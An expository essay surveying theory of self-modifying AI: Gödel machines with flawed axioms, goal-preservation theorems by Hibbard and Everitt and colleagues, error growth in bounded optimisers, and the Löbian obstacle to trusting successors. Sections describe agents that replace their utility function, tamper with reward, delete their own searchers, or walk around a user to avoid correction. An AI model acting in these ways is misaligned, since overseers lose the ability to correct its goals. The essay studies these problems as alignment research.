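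In October 2004 the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out on a mailing list that a Gödel machine's axioms might have bugs that the AI could not fix, such as a carelessly defined utility function. He didn't see how anyone could safely define a utility function for a general AI, and thought that Schmidhuber had not addressed the problem. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), replying under the subject line *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, called this the entire problem of "Friendly AI" in a nutshell, but thought it hardly fair to hold it against Schmidhuber unless he was planning to build the machine. That seems right about the theorem, which establishes optimality only relative to the given utility function, but Dai's objection still applies to anyone who does plan to build one.

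The designers have one way to get the repair through the gate, which is to reward the machine for accepting it. In the table, any reward that the written function values at more than 40 would be enough. The designers would first have to notice the fault, and they would need control over something that the written function counts. Changing the rewards from outside also raises other difficulties.

### Axioms that are too weak

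Errors in the axioms have more varied effects. Schmidhuber's sample reward axiom is a convenient test case. Written out, it is roughly

for all t₁ < t₂ ≤ T: if bits 17 and 18 of s(t₂) are "11", then R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3

where R(t₁, t₂) is the total reward between steps t₁ and t₂. He assumes that only external inputs can change these two bits. He uses the axiom to show what a reward axiom looks like, and doesn't discuss what would happen if it were missing or false, but the consequences follow from the way the machine works.

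Suppose "11" means that a customer has confirmed the arrival of a letter, but the designers forgot the axiom that assigns a value to a confirmation. The machine can use the instruction state2theorem, which turns the contents of memory into theorems, to record that "11" arrived at a certain step. However many arrivals it records, it can't derive their value from them. It therefore can't prove that a rewrite is useful by showing that it would bring in more confirmations, so it keeps its initial solver and does no worse than before.

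The machine can adopt any theorem of its present axioms as a new axiom. This shortens later proofs but doesn't let it prove anything new. In principle, it might also adopt a statement that its axioms imply is very probably true. If they also imply that relying on the statement is worth more than checking it every time, the machine could prove that a successor with the statement as an axiom would do better. But the old axioms must already connect the statement to something the machine can observe, and without the reward axiom nothing connects "11" to a reward.

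Dai suggested choosing the axioms so that the machine could justify a new proof checker only by proving that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster. This would stop the machine from weakening its gate, but it would also make the gaps in what the machine can prove permanent. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this, and said he had never come across a formal system for proving that a shortcut *probably* works. Two years later Schmidhuber wrote that designers can simply insert the traditional axioms of probability theory. Those axioms provide the rules for such proofs, but not the facts about the environment that the proofs also need.

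Designers can guard against weak axioms by adding more of them, but every addition is another statement that could be false.

### False axioms that nothing contradicts

Suppose the engineers misread the scanner's manual. The input "11" means a letter came back as misdelivered, so the axiom should have subtracted 3. The sorter currently receives 10 such inputs an hour. According to the axiom, a rewrite that would bring in 50 raises the hourly reward from 30 to 150. By the designers' values, it lowers the hourly total from −30 to −150. The proof is valid and the axioms are consistent, so the machine makes the change. It cannot discover the mistake by observation, because the axiom is its only source of information about what "11" is worth.

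A wrong reward axiom is a misspecified goal, but a false axiom about the physical world can do similar damage. Suppose a sorting robot has an axiom that its battery lasts 10,000 charges, when the battery actually fails after 1,000. The robot proves that it should work faster and recharge more often. Everything it observes is consistent with the axiom until the battery dies and the robot can no longer observe anything.

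To remove the false axiom, the machine would have to prove from its current axioms, including the false one, that the removal raises utility. Those axioms imply that sparing the battery only wastes time. The machine might still justify the removal for a reason unrelated to the axiom's falsehood, such as that a shorter list of axioms takes less time to search.

### Axioms that an observation contradicts

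If the machine uses classical logic, an observation that exposes the false axiom leaves the designers worse off than if the axiom had gone unexposed.

Suppose the reward axiom has its original form again, and the sorter also has a meter on which the postal company records payments. Another axiom states that the meter always shows the total reward so far. The company then cuts the payment for "11" from 3 to 1 without telling the machine. The machine's log shows one "11" and no other rewarded input, so the reward axiom gives a total of 3, but the meter reads 1. A proof technique that calls state2theorem on the log and the meter can now prove both that the total is 3 and that it is not 3.

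As with axioms that contradict each other, every statement now follows. The argument takes three steps:

1. The total is 3.
2. Therefore the total is 3, or this rewrite raises utility. (An "or" statement is true if one of its halves is.)
3. But the total is not 3. Therefore this rewrite raises utility.

The rewrite can be anything, because check() tests only the form of the last line. The gate now accepts every rewrite for which a proof technique completes these steps in time. The initial searcher runs short techniques first, so the machine would probably install whatever rewrite a short technique happened to produce. That could be a few arbitrary bits, which would most likely crash the machine. The gate would also accept the repair that scored 60 against 100, but nothing would make the search favour it.

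The safeguard in state2theorem against reading memory while it is changing doesn't help, because here the reading is accurate and the axiom is false. The axioms are also consistent, as the Global Optimality Theorem requires, until the observation is added, so no check before the machine was switched on could have found the problem.

One could switch to a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not make everything provable. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that a paraconsistent or inconsistent AI escapes the limits of its initial axioms, because chance or contact with the world can drive it into states that nobody could predict from them (quoted in Yudkowsky 2004, in another message from the same thread). He added that this carries obvious risks. Such an AI might abandon a good goal as easily as a bad one.

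Schmidhuber addresses this problem by using probabilities. If the machine has proved only that a prediction will come true with a probability below 1, a failed prediction does not necessarily cause a contradiction. For example, the axioms could state that the meter rises by 3 after each "11" with a probability of 0.998. A rise of 1 would then be unlikely, but it would not contradict the axioms.

He claims only that this avoids "certain issues" of consistency, and he is right to be cautious, because axioms that state something without a probability can still clash with an observation. The false axiom also stays in place. Suppose that axiom treats every payment as independent of the others. A hundred wrong payments in a row then have a probability of about 1 in 10²⁷⁰, but they don't contradict the axioms, and the machine still expects 3 next time. It can learn from them only if its axioms allow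 for another explanation, such as a cut in payments.

### A set of environments that omits the real one

The explanations available to the machine come from M, the designers' set of possible environments. Suppose M contains just two. In environment A, each letter sorted brings in an "11" with a probability of 0.9, and in environment B with a probability of 0.1. The designers give each a prior probability of 1/2. After one "11", the probability of A is

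(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and after a second it is about 0.988. A machine that started out favouring B would get there as well, a little later. Evidence can correct a wrong belief as long as the truth is somewhere in M.

Now suppose the real environment is neither. Customers confirm nine letters in ten as long as the sorter checks addresses, and none once it stops. While the check is running, the evidence overwhelmingly favors A. The sorter handles 100 letters an hour and could handle 150 without the check, so in A, dropping the check would raise hourly reward from 100 × 0.9 × 3 = 270 to 150 × 0.9 × 3 = 405. Once the machine proves that this rewrite raises expected utility, it deletes the check, and its reward falls to zero.

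The confirmations have stopped, so the machine becomes nearly certain of B, which is also wrong. It never identifies the real environment because M leaves out that environment's distribution. This amounts to giving the distribution a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

The gate also rejects adding the missing environment to M, just as it rejected the better goal. According to the machine's axioms, M already contains the real environment, so anything the machine adds is certainly false and takes time to reason about. The addition therefore lowers expected utility.

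The narrowest M that Schmidhuber mentions is a single environment that the designers can predict completely. A less extreme choice assumes that the current input always identifies the state of the world, which is false wherever the input can leave out something important. A narrower M lets the machine prove more, so designers who want early self-improvement have a reason to risk making M too narrow.

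### What the machine can repair from inside

| Error | Can the machine repair it? |
|---|---|
| Poor initial solver | Yes, if it finds a proof: a better solver earns more |
| Slow proof searcher | Yes, if it finds a proof: wasted steps cost reward |
| Clumsy formula for the right goal | Yes, if it finds a proof: an equivalent formula saves time |
| Wrong belief about which environment in M is real | Yes, with enough evidence |
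| Missing axiom | Only if the other axioms imply it, or make it probable enough to rely on |
| Misspecified utility function or reward axiom | No: the repair scores lower on the present function |
| False axiom that nothing contradicts | No, except by accident |
| Real environment missing from M | No: by the axioms, adding it gains nothing |
| Axiom that an observation contradicts | The gate accepts any rewrite, good or bad |

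The machine can repair errors that lower its calculated utility, because removing them counts as a gain. But an error in how it calculates utility does not show up as a loss.

A "yes" in the table depends on timing. A robot with a mistaken but correctable belief about a cliff edge may drive over the edge before it gathers enough evidence to correct the belief. A "no" has exceptions, because a machine with false axioms can prove false target theorems, and one of them might happen to favour a better goal. For example, if the axioms wrongly implied that the company would pay 50 for the replacement in the table of scores, the machine would install the right function on the basis of a false theorem.

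### When the machine deletes its proof searcher

A Gödel machine can also lose the ability to make repairs, because it may delete its proof searcher if it proves that repeating one action forever yields the most utility. Schmidhuber calls environments where this is true uninteresting, but with false axioms the machine could prove this in any environment.

Suppose that pressing a lever takes ten steps and always produces an "11", worth 3, and that the machine has a million steps left. The searcher uses half of those steps. If the machine never deleted the searcher, it would press the lever 50,000 times and earn 150,000. Deleting the searcher now takes 1,000 steps and leaves time for 99,900 presses, worth 299,700. Keeping the searcher for now is worth more than 150,000, because it might find the same rewrite later. But if it did so after 10,000 steps, the machine would earn 298,200, which is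 still less than by switching now. The machine can therefore prove that the rewrite is better, and it deletes the searcher.

If the lever then breaks after 200,000 steps, a machine with a proof searcher could look for another source of reward, provided that its axioms allowed for broken levers. This machine has no searcher, so it keeps pressing the lever and can no longer repair any of its errors, including those it could have repaired before.

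The machine may also have deleted the utility function. If the lever-pressing program never uses the function, deleting it frees memory without changing what the program does. The initial goal then remains only in the behaviour it selected, which is as permanent as anything else in the machine. Engineers who wanted to correct the goal would have no formula to edit and would have to replace the program.

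### Locking the goal and the axioms

Since the machine can rewrite the text of its goal, designers might prefer to lock that text. Zhang and colleagues seem to do this in their version of the Gödel machine. They start with a program that reads its own source code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and writes out a modified program that runs next. To turn it into a Gödel machine, they use a proof checker as the evaluator and a proof searcher to make the modifications, and they add the axioms and the utility function as "read-only data".

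The two designs are provably equivalent. Each machine of one design has a counterpart in the other that starts from the same code, makes the same rewrites in the same order, and interacts with the environment in the same way between rewrites.

The equivalence holds only if the program can still rewrite the "read-only" data. Schmidhuber's machine can replace its utility function with an equivalent that takes less computation, or with a different one if the reward for switching is high enough, and a locked machine could do neither. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the program can also rewrite the text of the axioms, whose protection they call "evaluative rather than structural". "Read-only" seems to mean only that each round of the program takes the data as given. They add that the program really cannot rewrite the stream of rewards, because it comes from outside.

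Another of their theorems shows that a rule inside a program has no protection apart from the gate that decides which rewrites to accept. They prove that their basic program can reach any source code through some series of self-rewrites, and conclude that no safety rule written into a program has a structural guarantee of staying there. This seems to suggest that goals are easy to lose, but the proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change. A proof checker would stop many of those series at the first step, and Zhang and colleagues note that a stricter evaluator limits which paths a program actually takes. A proof gate gives a utility function strong protection, whether the function is right or wrong.

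They advise keeping safeguards where the program has no write access, with a human veto over self-rewrites, regular audits by outsiders, and gating equipment that is physically separate from the system. Unlike a proof gate, a person can refuse a rewrite even when its proof is valid. Moser and colleagues point out that their impossibility theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a human. But a veto can only block changes. It could stop the sorter's intended score from falling from 10 to 5, but to raise it to 80, someone has to write and install the better function. Any lock that stops the program from changing its own goal must therefore still let people change it.

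## The same commitment without proofs: Hibbard and Everitt on utility maximisers

A Gödel machine needs a proof before every rewrite, and it evaluates the future by its current utility function. Either feature could tie it to its first goal. Studying agents that don't use proofs helps to separate the two. Such an agent calculates the expected utility of each possible action, including rewriting itself, and takes the best one. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued informally that intelligent systems would preserve their goals, because future versions with the same goal are more likely to achieve it. Researchers later made this argument precise with theorems and found cases in which it fails.

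### Hibbard's agent that never rewrites itself

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard designed agents with no incentive to falsify their own observations. He then asked whether such an agent might replace its utility function with one that rewarded false observations.

At each step his agent has a history h, the record of its actions and observations so far. A policy π takes this history and returns the next action a′ and the policy π′ that will run at the next step. The value of a policy is

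v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′)

Here u(h) is the utility of the present situation. The last term is the value of what comes after action a′, averaged over the observations that might follow. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The optimal agent, π*, picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value. If keeping π* and switching to another policy have equal value, the agent keeps π*. Hibbard based this rule on the strict > in Schmidhuber's target theorem.

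Hibbard's Proposition 4 states that π* always chooses itself as the next policy. The proof is by contradiction. π* would switch to another policy only for a strict gain, so the other policy would have to do better than π* after at least one possible observation. But π* takes the best available combination of action and next policy after every observation, so no policy can do better.

Hibbard remarks that this agrees with Schmidhuber's conclusion about rewriting the utility function, though Hibbard's agent proves nothing before it acts. They agree because the formula uses the same u to score every future step, whichever policy is running by then, so a successor with a different goal would earn no utility for achieving it.

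A Gödel machine does rewrite itself, because it starts with a poor solver and its computations take time, whereas Hibbard's agent is optimal from the start and its calculations use no time or resources. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) adds the explicit assumption that the agent has enough computing resources to work out the values.

The proposition seems to imply that the agent can never improve its predictions either. Hibbard answers that an agent cannot use its existing model of the world to foresee that a different model would predict better. It has to learn the better model from its history, so he makes learning part of the agent's definition rather than one of its choices. The Gödel machine had the same difficulty with an environment missing from M.

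Even an agent that learns its goal can have a fixed utility function. Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent several candidate functions and letting evidence shift the probability of each. Hibbard points out that the probability-weighted average of the candidates is a single function of the history, and that this function never changes. If customer complaints made a letter sorter put more weight on accuracy and less on speed, the rule for turning complaints into weights would stay the same.

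### Three ways to value a self-rewrite

Hibbard's formula is only one that a designer might write. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, compares three formulas. In its model, an action at step t has two parts. One affects the world, like a move in chess, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at step t + 1. If the agent selects its current one, nothing is rewritten. The agent can make any rewrite at any step. No real system has that much freedom, but a guarantee for this agent also applies to agents with less freedom.

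Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here. A policy takes the whole history as its input, so it can already contain rules for responding to new experience.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its initial utility function, u₁, is the reward it receives, which depends on making legal moves and winning. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Whether the agent enters the command depends on how it calculates the value Q of an action:

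- Hedonistic: Q = E_ig [ uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ² uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + … ]
- Ignorant: Q = E_ig [ uₜ(hₜ) + γ uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ² uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … ]
- Realistic: Q = E_re [ uₜ(hₜ) + γ uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ² uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … ]

In these formulas, hₜ is the history up to and including step t, without the record of rewrites. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, while the ignorant and realistic agents use their present function throughout. E_ig is the expected value calculated as if the present policy would choose all future actions, even after a rewrite, while E_re is the expected value calculated using the policies that the rewrites install.

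Suppose γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent earns an average reward of 0.6 a step while it plays to win. With the constant function, every move scores the same, so it would play at random and earn 0.1 a step. The command takes effect one step after the agent enters it.

| Agent | Value of keeping u₁ | Value of entering the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
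| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command. Theorem 14 generalises this by showing that always choosing the constant function is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent. Every future step then scores 1, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible. The result also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its successor's behaviour. Such an agent could foresee every lost game and still make the switch, because the utility function that gave losses a lower score will have been replaced. Everitt and his co-authors consider the worst outcome to be a "survival agent", which acts only to stay in existence and keep receiving its perfect score, and might be hard for people to stop.

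The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself. According to Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in one rewrite have the same value for it, because its prediction of the future ignores what the rewrite does. It has no reason to enter or avoid the command, so it may ruin itself by accident.

The realistic agent leaves its goal alone. Theorem 16 concerns an agent whose first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic formula. For every history h that the agent actually reaches, and every later policy πₜ that it adopts,

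Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Judged by the initial utility function, the later policy's choice is worth exactly as much as the choice π₁ would have made. The proof goes step by step, assuming at each step that the current policy chooses optimally. If a possible successor would choose badly after some observation, installing π₁ instead would be at least as good after every observation and strictly better after that one. The agent assigns every observation a positive probability, so the bad successor has a lower expected value than π₁, and the current policy does not install it.

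Theorem 16 is stronger than Proposition 4 because it covers all optimal policies, however they break ties. Hibbard proved only that one optimal policy, chosen with a tie-breaking rule, never modifies itself, and his statement is also true of ignorant agents. By its own calculation, an ignorant agent loses nothing by staying as it is, but it also loses nothing by damaging itself. Even under Theorem 16, an optimal policy may make changes that don't reduce utility as measured by u₁, as the relaxed Gödel machine does, so the text of the goal can still change.

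In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler recently challenged the idea that rational agents must preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of its goals. This seems right about rationality in general, and the hedonistic agent is a good example of a consistent maximiser that drops its goal. But the argument does not seem to affect Theorem 16, which depends only on the realistic agent's design and not on a principle that forbids abandoning goals. That agent compares 1.5 with 6 while u₁ is still in force, and its design makes it choose the higher number.

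### What "safe" means in Theorem 16

The title of Theorem 16 calls the realistic agent's modifications safe. The paper measures an agent's performance by its expected utility according to u₁, "tacitly assuming" that u₁ captures what people want. Realistic agents maximise the same quantity, and the paper calls their high performance "nearly tautological".

A modification is safe in this sense if it leaves the agent equally good at maximising u₁, even if u₁ is wrong. A realistic letter sorter would go on maximising letters per hour, and that would count as safe under Theorem 16. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the theorem for the conclusion that an agent can rewrite itself without harm if, and only if, it judges the future by its present goal. This conclusion holds only if harm is measured by u₁ and the agent also predicts what its successor will do.

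Everitt and his co-authors acknowledge that if the designers specified u₁ incorrectly and later want to change it, "the agent will resist such changes." They add that an agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. It could then be stuck with a wrong model of the world as well as a wrong goal.

The prediction of resistance goes beyond the theorem, because in the 2016 model only the agent can change its utility function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies a model in which a user can change it too. An agent moves around a grid and pushes objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the function. A realistic agent walks around the user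 and keeps collecting rocks.

The same grid shows that an agent can judge the future by its present goal without resisting correction. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that scores the future by its current reward function but plans as if that function would go on choosing all its actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and then collects diamonds. It resembles the ignorant agent, and the same indifference that left the chess player open to accidents allows the user to correct it. Which design is better depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes to the goal or about being unable to change it deliberately.

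### What the theorems assume

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite will do. If the chess agent did not know what the command did, it might enter the command while trying out inputs. The 2016 paper lists relaxing this assumption as an important next step.

The agent's beliefs and utilities must also not depend on its rewrites. Everitt and colleagues later split this condition into three and gave examples of what can go wrong:

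- The reward function must be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The customer who paid the Gödel machine to switch goals was exploiting the same gap.
- It must carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.
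- It must score states of the world and not later reward functions. A function that gave points for its own replacement would obviously not last.

A rewrite in the 2016 model also leaves the agent's ability to learn intact, but in a real program a rewrite can change the learning routine too. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that rewrites that raise expected performance can destroy the statistical conditions for learning from later data. The agent may then no longer be able to generalise from a limited amount of corrective feedback. A planner with perfect foresight would count this loss against the rewrite, but one that estimates the gain from near-term performance could miss it.

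The theorem also doesn't protect the reward signal, so an agent can keep its utility function unchanged and still corrupt the function's input. The chess agent's u₁ is whatever reward it receives, so tampering with the chess program to make it report constant wins would score highly by u₁, as the paper notes in a footnote.

### How small errors can grow

The remaining assumption is perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the 2016 model but let the agent make small mistakes. They define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choices cost it at most ε of the total discounted utility it could have had. With ε = 0 they recover Theorem 16. (They add that the equation holds only with probability 1 and not in every history, though this makes no difference if every observation has a positive probability,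 as both papers assume.)

With any larger ε, the agent can come to lose far more than ε. Measured from step t onwards, the loss can be as large as

min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

The reason is discounting, which makes a loss of δ that begins at step t count as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at step 1, when the agent chooses its first successor. An agent that tolerates an error of ε at step 1 therefore tolerates a later loss of up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with t until it reaches the maximum possible loss.

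In their worst case, action 1 always earns 1, action 0 earns nothing, and each policy installs the next. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the policies can choose action 1 for 66 steps and action 0 forever after. From step 67 the agent loses the full 10 available to it, but discounted to step 1 that loss is only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted error. Making ε a hundred times smaller delays the switch by only 44 steps.

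Other imperfections have different effects if the agent still optimises perfectly. Every row of the table uses γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, but ε measures a different kind of error in each.

| Imperfection | Greatest loss | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε worse than the best | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
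| Predicted probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |

Tětek and colleagues found that the losses in the last two rows do not grow with time, and neither does the loss from discounting the future too heavily. They conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents with imperfect knowledge than for agents that choose imperfectly. But these losses do not shrink either, and the agent with the slightly wrong utility function keeps it and continues to lose utility because of the error. The result is also reassuring only when errors are small. If the function can be wrong by 0.5 per step, the formula allows a loss of 10, which is all the utility the agent could have obtained.

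These are worst cases, and most ε-optimisers need not do so badly. Someone who really valued the future at the agent's discount rate would lose only ε. The danger is to designers who care about the long run and added discounting to make the calculations manageable.

### What a proof adds

A Gödel machine's commitment to its goal comes from scoring the future by its present utility function while correctly predicting what a successor with another function would do, not from its proofs. If its designers gave it the hedonistic formula instead, the target theorem for the chess agent's command would amount to 10 > 6, and the proof would be short because it needs hardly any facts about chess. The machine would prove that abandoning its goal was an improvement and then abandon it. Everitt and colleagues say Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose judging the future by the present function,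 and the idea works just as well without his proof searcher.

A proof does guard against miscalculation. Theorem 16 depends on an agent that always chooses perfectly, which nobody can build. The proof gate is a much weaker requirement, because it has to be right only about the rewrites it accepts. Suppose a Gödel machine with true axioms and γ = 0.9 is already choosing action 1 at every step. Switching to the chain that collapses at step 67 would lower its expected utility by 0.0096. An ε-optimiser may accept that loss, but the Gödel machine doesn't switch, because it cannot prove that switching is a gain. The drawback is that it also rejects good rewrites that lack a proof.

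An agent that miscalculates may also drift away from a misspecified utility function, though nothing makes it drift towards the one its designers wanted. A sound proof gate with true axioms prevents even this accidental drift.

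## Can a proof-based agent trust a successor that uses the same axioms?

A proof gate prevents accidental drift only if the machine can prove what a successor will do. If the successor has its own proof gate, the machine must show in advance that anything the successor proves will be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) that Martin Löb's 1955 theorem blocks the obvious way of showing this when the successor uses the same axioms.

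### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Anyone who relies on T presumably accepts □P → P, "if T proves P, then P is true", for every statement P. Löb's theorem concerns what happens when T itself proves this:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P, which makes the statement redundant. For example, let P be "deleting the hourly recount raises utility". If T can't prove P, then it also can't prove "if T proves that deleting the recount raises utility, then deleting the recount raises utility".

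The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, constructed with Gödel's methods, that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P. Assume that T proves □P → P.

1. Suppose T proves L. Since a mechanical check can confirm any valid proof, T also proves □L. L amounts to □L → P, so by modus ponens T proves P.
2. T can reproduce the reasoning in line 1, so T proves □L → □P.
3. Together with the assumption, this means that T proves □L → P.
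4. But □L → P is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore also □L.
5. From lines 3 and 4, T proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

A real machine can check proofs only up to some length, but the problem remains because the theorem also has a bounded version, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) takes from work by Andrew Critch. Suppose T proves, for every length limit k above some threshold, that if P(k) has a proof within the limit, then P(k) is true. Then P(k) has such a proof whenever k is large enough. The paper applies this to a program that cooperates with another program only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. When the program meets its own copy, finding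 a proof that they cooperate makes them cooperate, and the search finds one if the limit is large enough. A self-rewriting machine needs to avoid such self-fulfilling proofs, because proving that a rewrite is good doesn't make it good.

### How the theorem blocks a successor

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive the obstacle for an agent that closely resembles a Gödel machine. The agent has a *fallback*, a default action such as doing nothing, and a *suggester*, a clever but not fully trusted program that proposes other actions. Each proposal must come with a proof from the axioms T that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent carries out the proposal if the proof is valid and otherwise uses the fallback.

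An outside observer who believes the theorems of T can easily see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, because the agent either takes the fallback or has a proof that something else is at least as good.

Now suppose the proposal is to rewrite the agent into a successor of the same design, with a new suggester and a new fallback. To justify this, the agent has to repeat the observer's argument inside T:

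1. The utility of rewriting depends on what the successor does after each observation it might make.
2. If the successor always used its new fallback, the result would be at least as good as the present fallback.
3. After each observation, the successor either uses its fallback or takes an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
4. Whatever the successor proves is true.
5. Therefore rewriting is at least as good as the present fallback.

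Lines 1 and 2 describe the environment and the new fallback, and the agent may well be able to prove them. It can prove line 3 from the successor's source code. Line 4 is harder because, if the successor also uses T, then T has to prove that its own theorems are true, at least those that compare an action with the fallback. By Löb's theorem, T can do that only if it already proves that every action the successor could take, after any observation, is at least as good as the fallback. For a letter sorter whose fallback is to change nothing, T would have to prove that wiping the disk is at least as good as changing nothing.

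This is the *Löbian obstacle*. If the axioms are true, line 4 is also true, and the designers may be quite sure of it, but the agent can't use it. A better proof searcher wouldn't help, because the required proof doesn't exist. The obstacle doesn't mean the successor is dangerous.

The same difficulty arises in an example from the mathematician Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), in which a machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant reports that it has proved A, the statement that the machine needs before it may act. The machine can conclude from the report that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it can already conclude that the check will succeed. Likewise, if the machine finds a short proof that an astronomically long proof of A exists,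 it still can't act on A.

### Which rewrites a Gödel machine could still approve

Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback is to go on being a Gödel machine. Doubt about the axioms therefore affects both sides of the target theorem, which compares switching to a rewrite with carrying on. A successor that uses the same axioms might prove something false and ruin itself. But the machine itself might also prove something false if it carried on, and by luck this could lead it to install the best possible program. Because the machine can't rule this out, Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't prove a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. The Global Optimality Theorem still holds, but it applies only to rewrites for which the machine has proved a target theorem, and there may be very few of those.

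Suppose a machine spends the first half of its life examining a million proposed rewrites with their proofs, and the second half running its solver. One proposal would install a faster proof checker, so that the successor could examine two million. Calling this an improvement because a longer search is more likely to find something good assumes that none of the extra million proofs leads to a harmful rewrite. The machine could check those proofs one at a time, but then it would be doing the successor's work. To approve them all at once, it must establish that whenever one of these proofs concludes that a rewrite R is an improvement, R is an improvement. If the set of proofs is rich enough, the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that the machine can establish this for a given R only if it can prove directly that R is an improvement, in which case it could install R itself.

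This informal argument shows that the most natural justification for a rewrite fails, but not that a Gödel machine will never rewrite itself. A rigorous version is hard to write down, partly because the machine only has to show that a later proposal is safe if the successor would reach it before changing itself in some other way. Proving anything about a Gödel machine's behaviour is difficult, which is a problem for the machine itself because it has to do so before every rewrite.

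Suppose the machine's code contains a pointless delay, and removing it makes everything run twice as fast. The successor could examine the same million proposals in a quarter of its life and give the time saved to the solver. To justify that, the machine mainly has to prove that its solver does better with more time. If the successor instead spends the time on another million proposals, the difficulty returns. So the machine can benefit from being faster, but it can't easily get the compounding gains that were one of the main attractions of self-rewriting, where each faster searcher finds a still faster one.

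Some rewrites may avoid the obstacle. In the earlier worked example, one rewrite doubled the solver's speed and left the searcher unchanged. If the searcher runs the same course with either solver, it makes the same later rewrites, whether or not the theorems behind them are true. Those rewrites then contribute equally to both sides of the target theorem, so the machine only has to prove that the new solver gains more utility in the meantime. The argument requires that condition, which is uncertain because the searcher's proofs can depend on what the solver has done.

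A successor with no proof searcher, such as the program that presses a lever forever, is also easier to approve. It will never act on a later proof, so the left side of the target theorem requires no trust in later proofs. The right side is still a problem unless the axioms limit the utility any program could gain by carrying on and the rewrite's utility exceeds that limit. The obstacle is therefore more severe for rewrites that would leave the machine able to improve further than for those that would end its self-improvement.

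### Giving each successor weaker axioms

Löb's theorem prevents T from proving that T is reliable, but a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is. Fallenstein and Soares, following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, describe how an agent could use this. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove line 4 for a successor that uses T₆, so the argument works.

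The successor can then approve a successor that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way. People sometimes call this limited supply of logical strength a *telomere*, after the caps on chromosomes that get shorter as cells divide.

The designers can start the agent at a much higher level by combining the axioms of every Tₙ into one system, T_ω. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor at any numbered level, so it can choose whether the successor should have a thousand more rewrites or a billion. Levels above T_ω would let it postpone this choice. But each rewrite must move to a lower level, and every descending sequence of this kind ends after finitely many steps, however high it starts.

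Fallenstein and Soares don't find this solution particularly satisfactory. It seems less bad in practice than in principle.

A billion rewrites may be plenty, and ZFC is more than enough for ordinary reasoning about letters and conveyor belts. But a machine that reaches the bottom can no longer approve successors, so it keeps whatever gate and utility function it has at that point.

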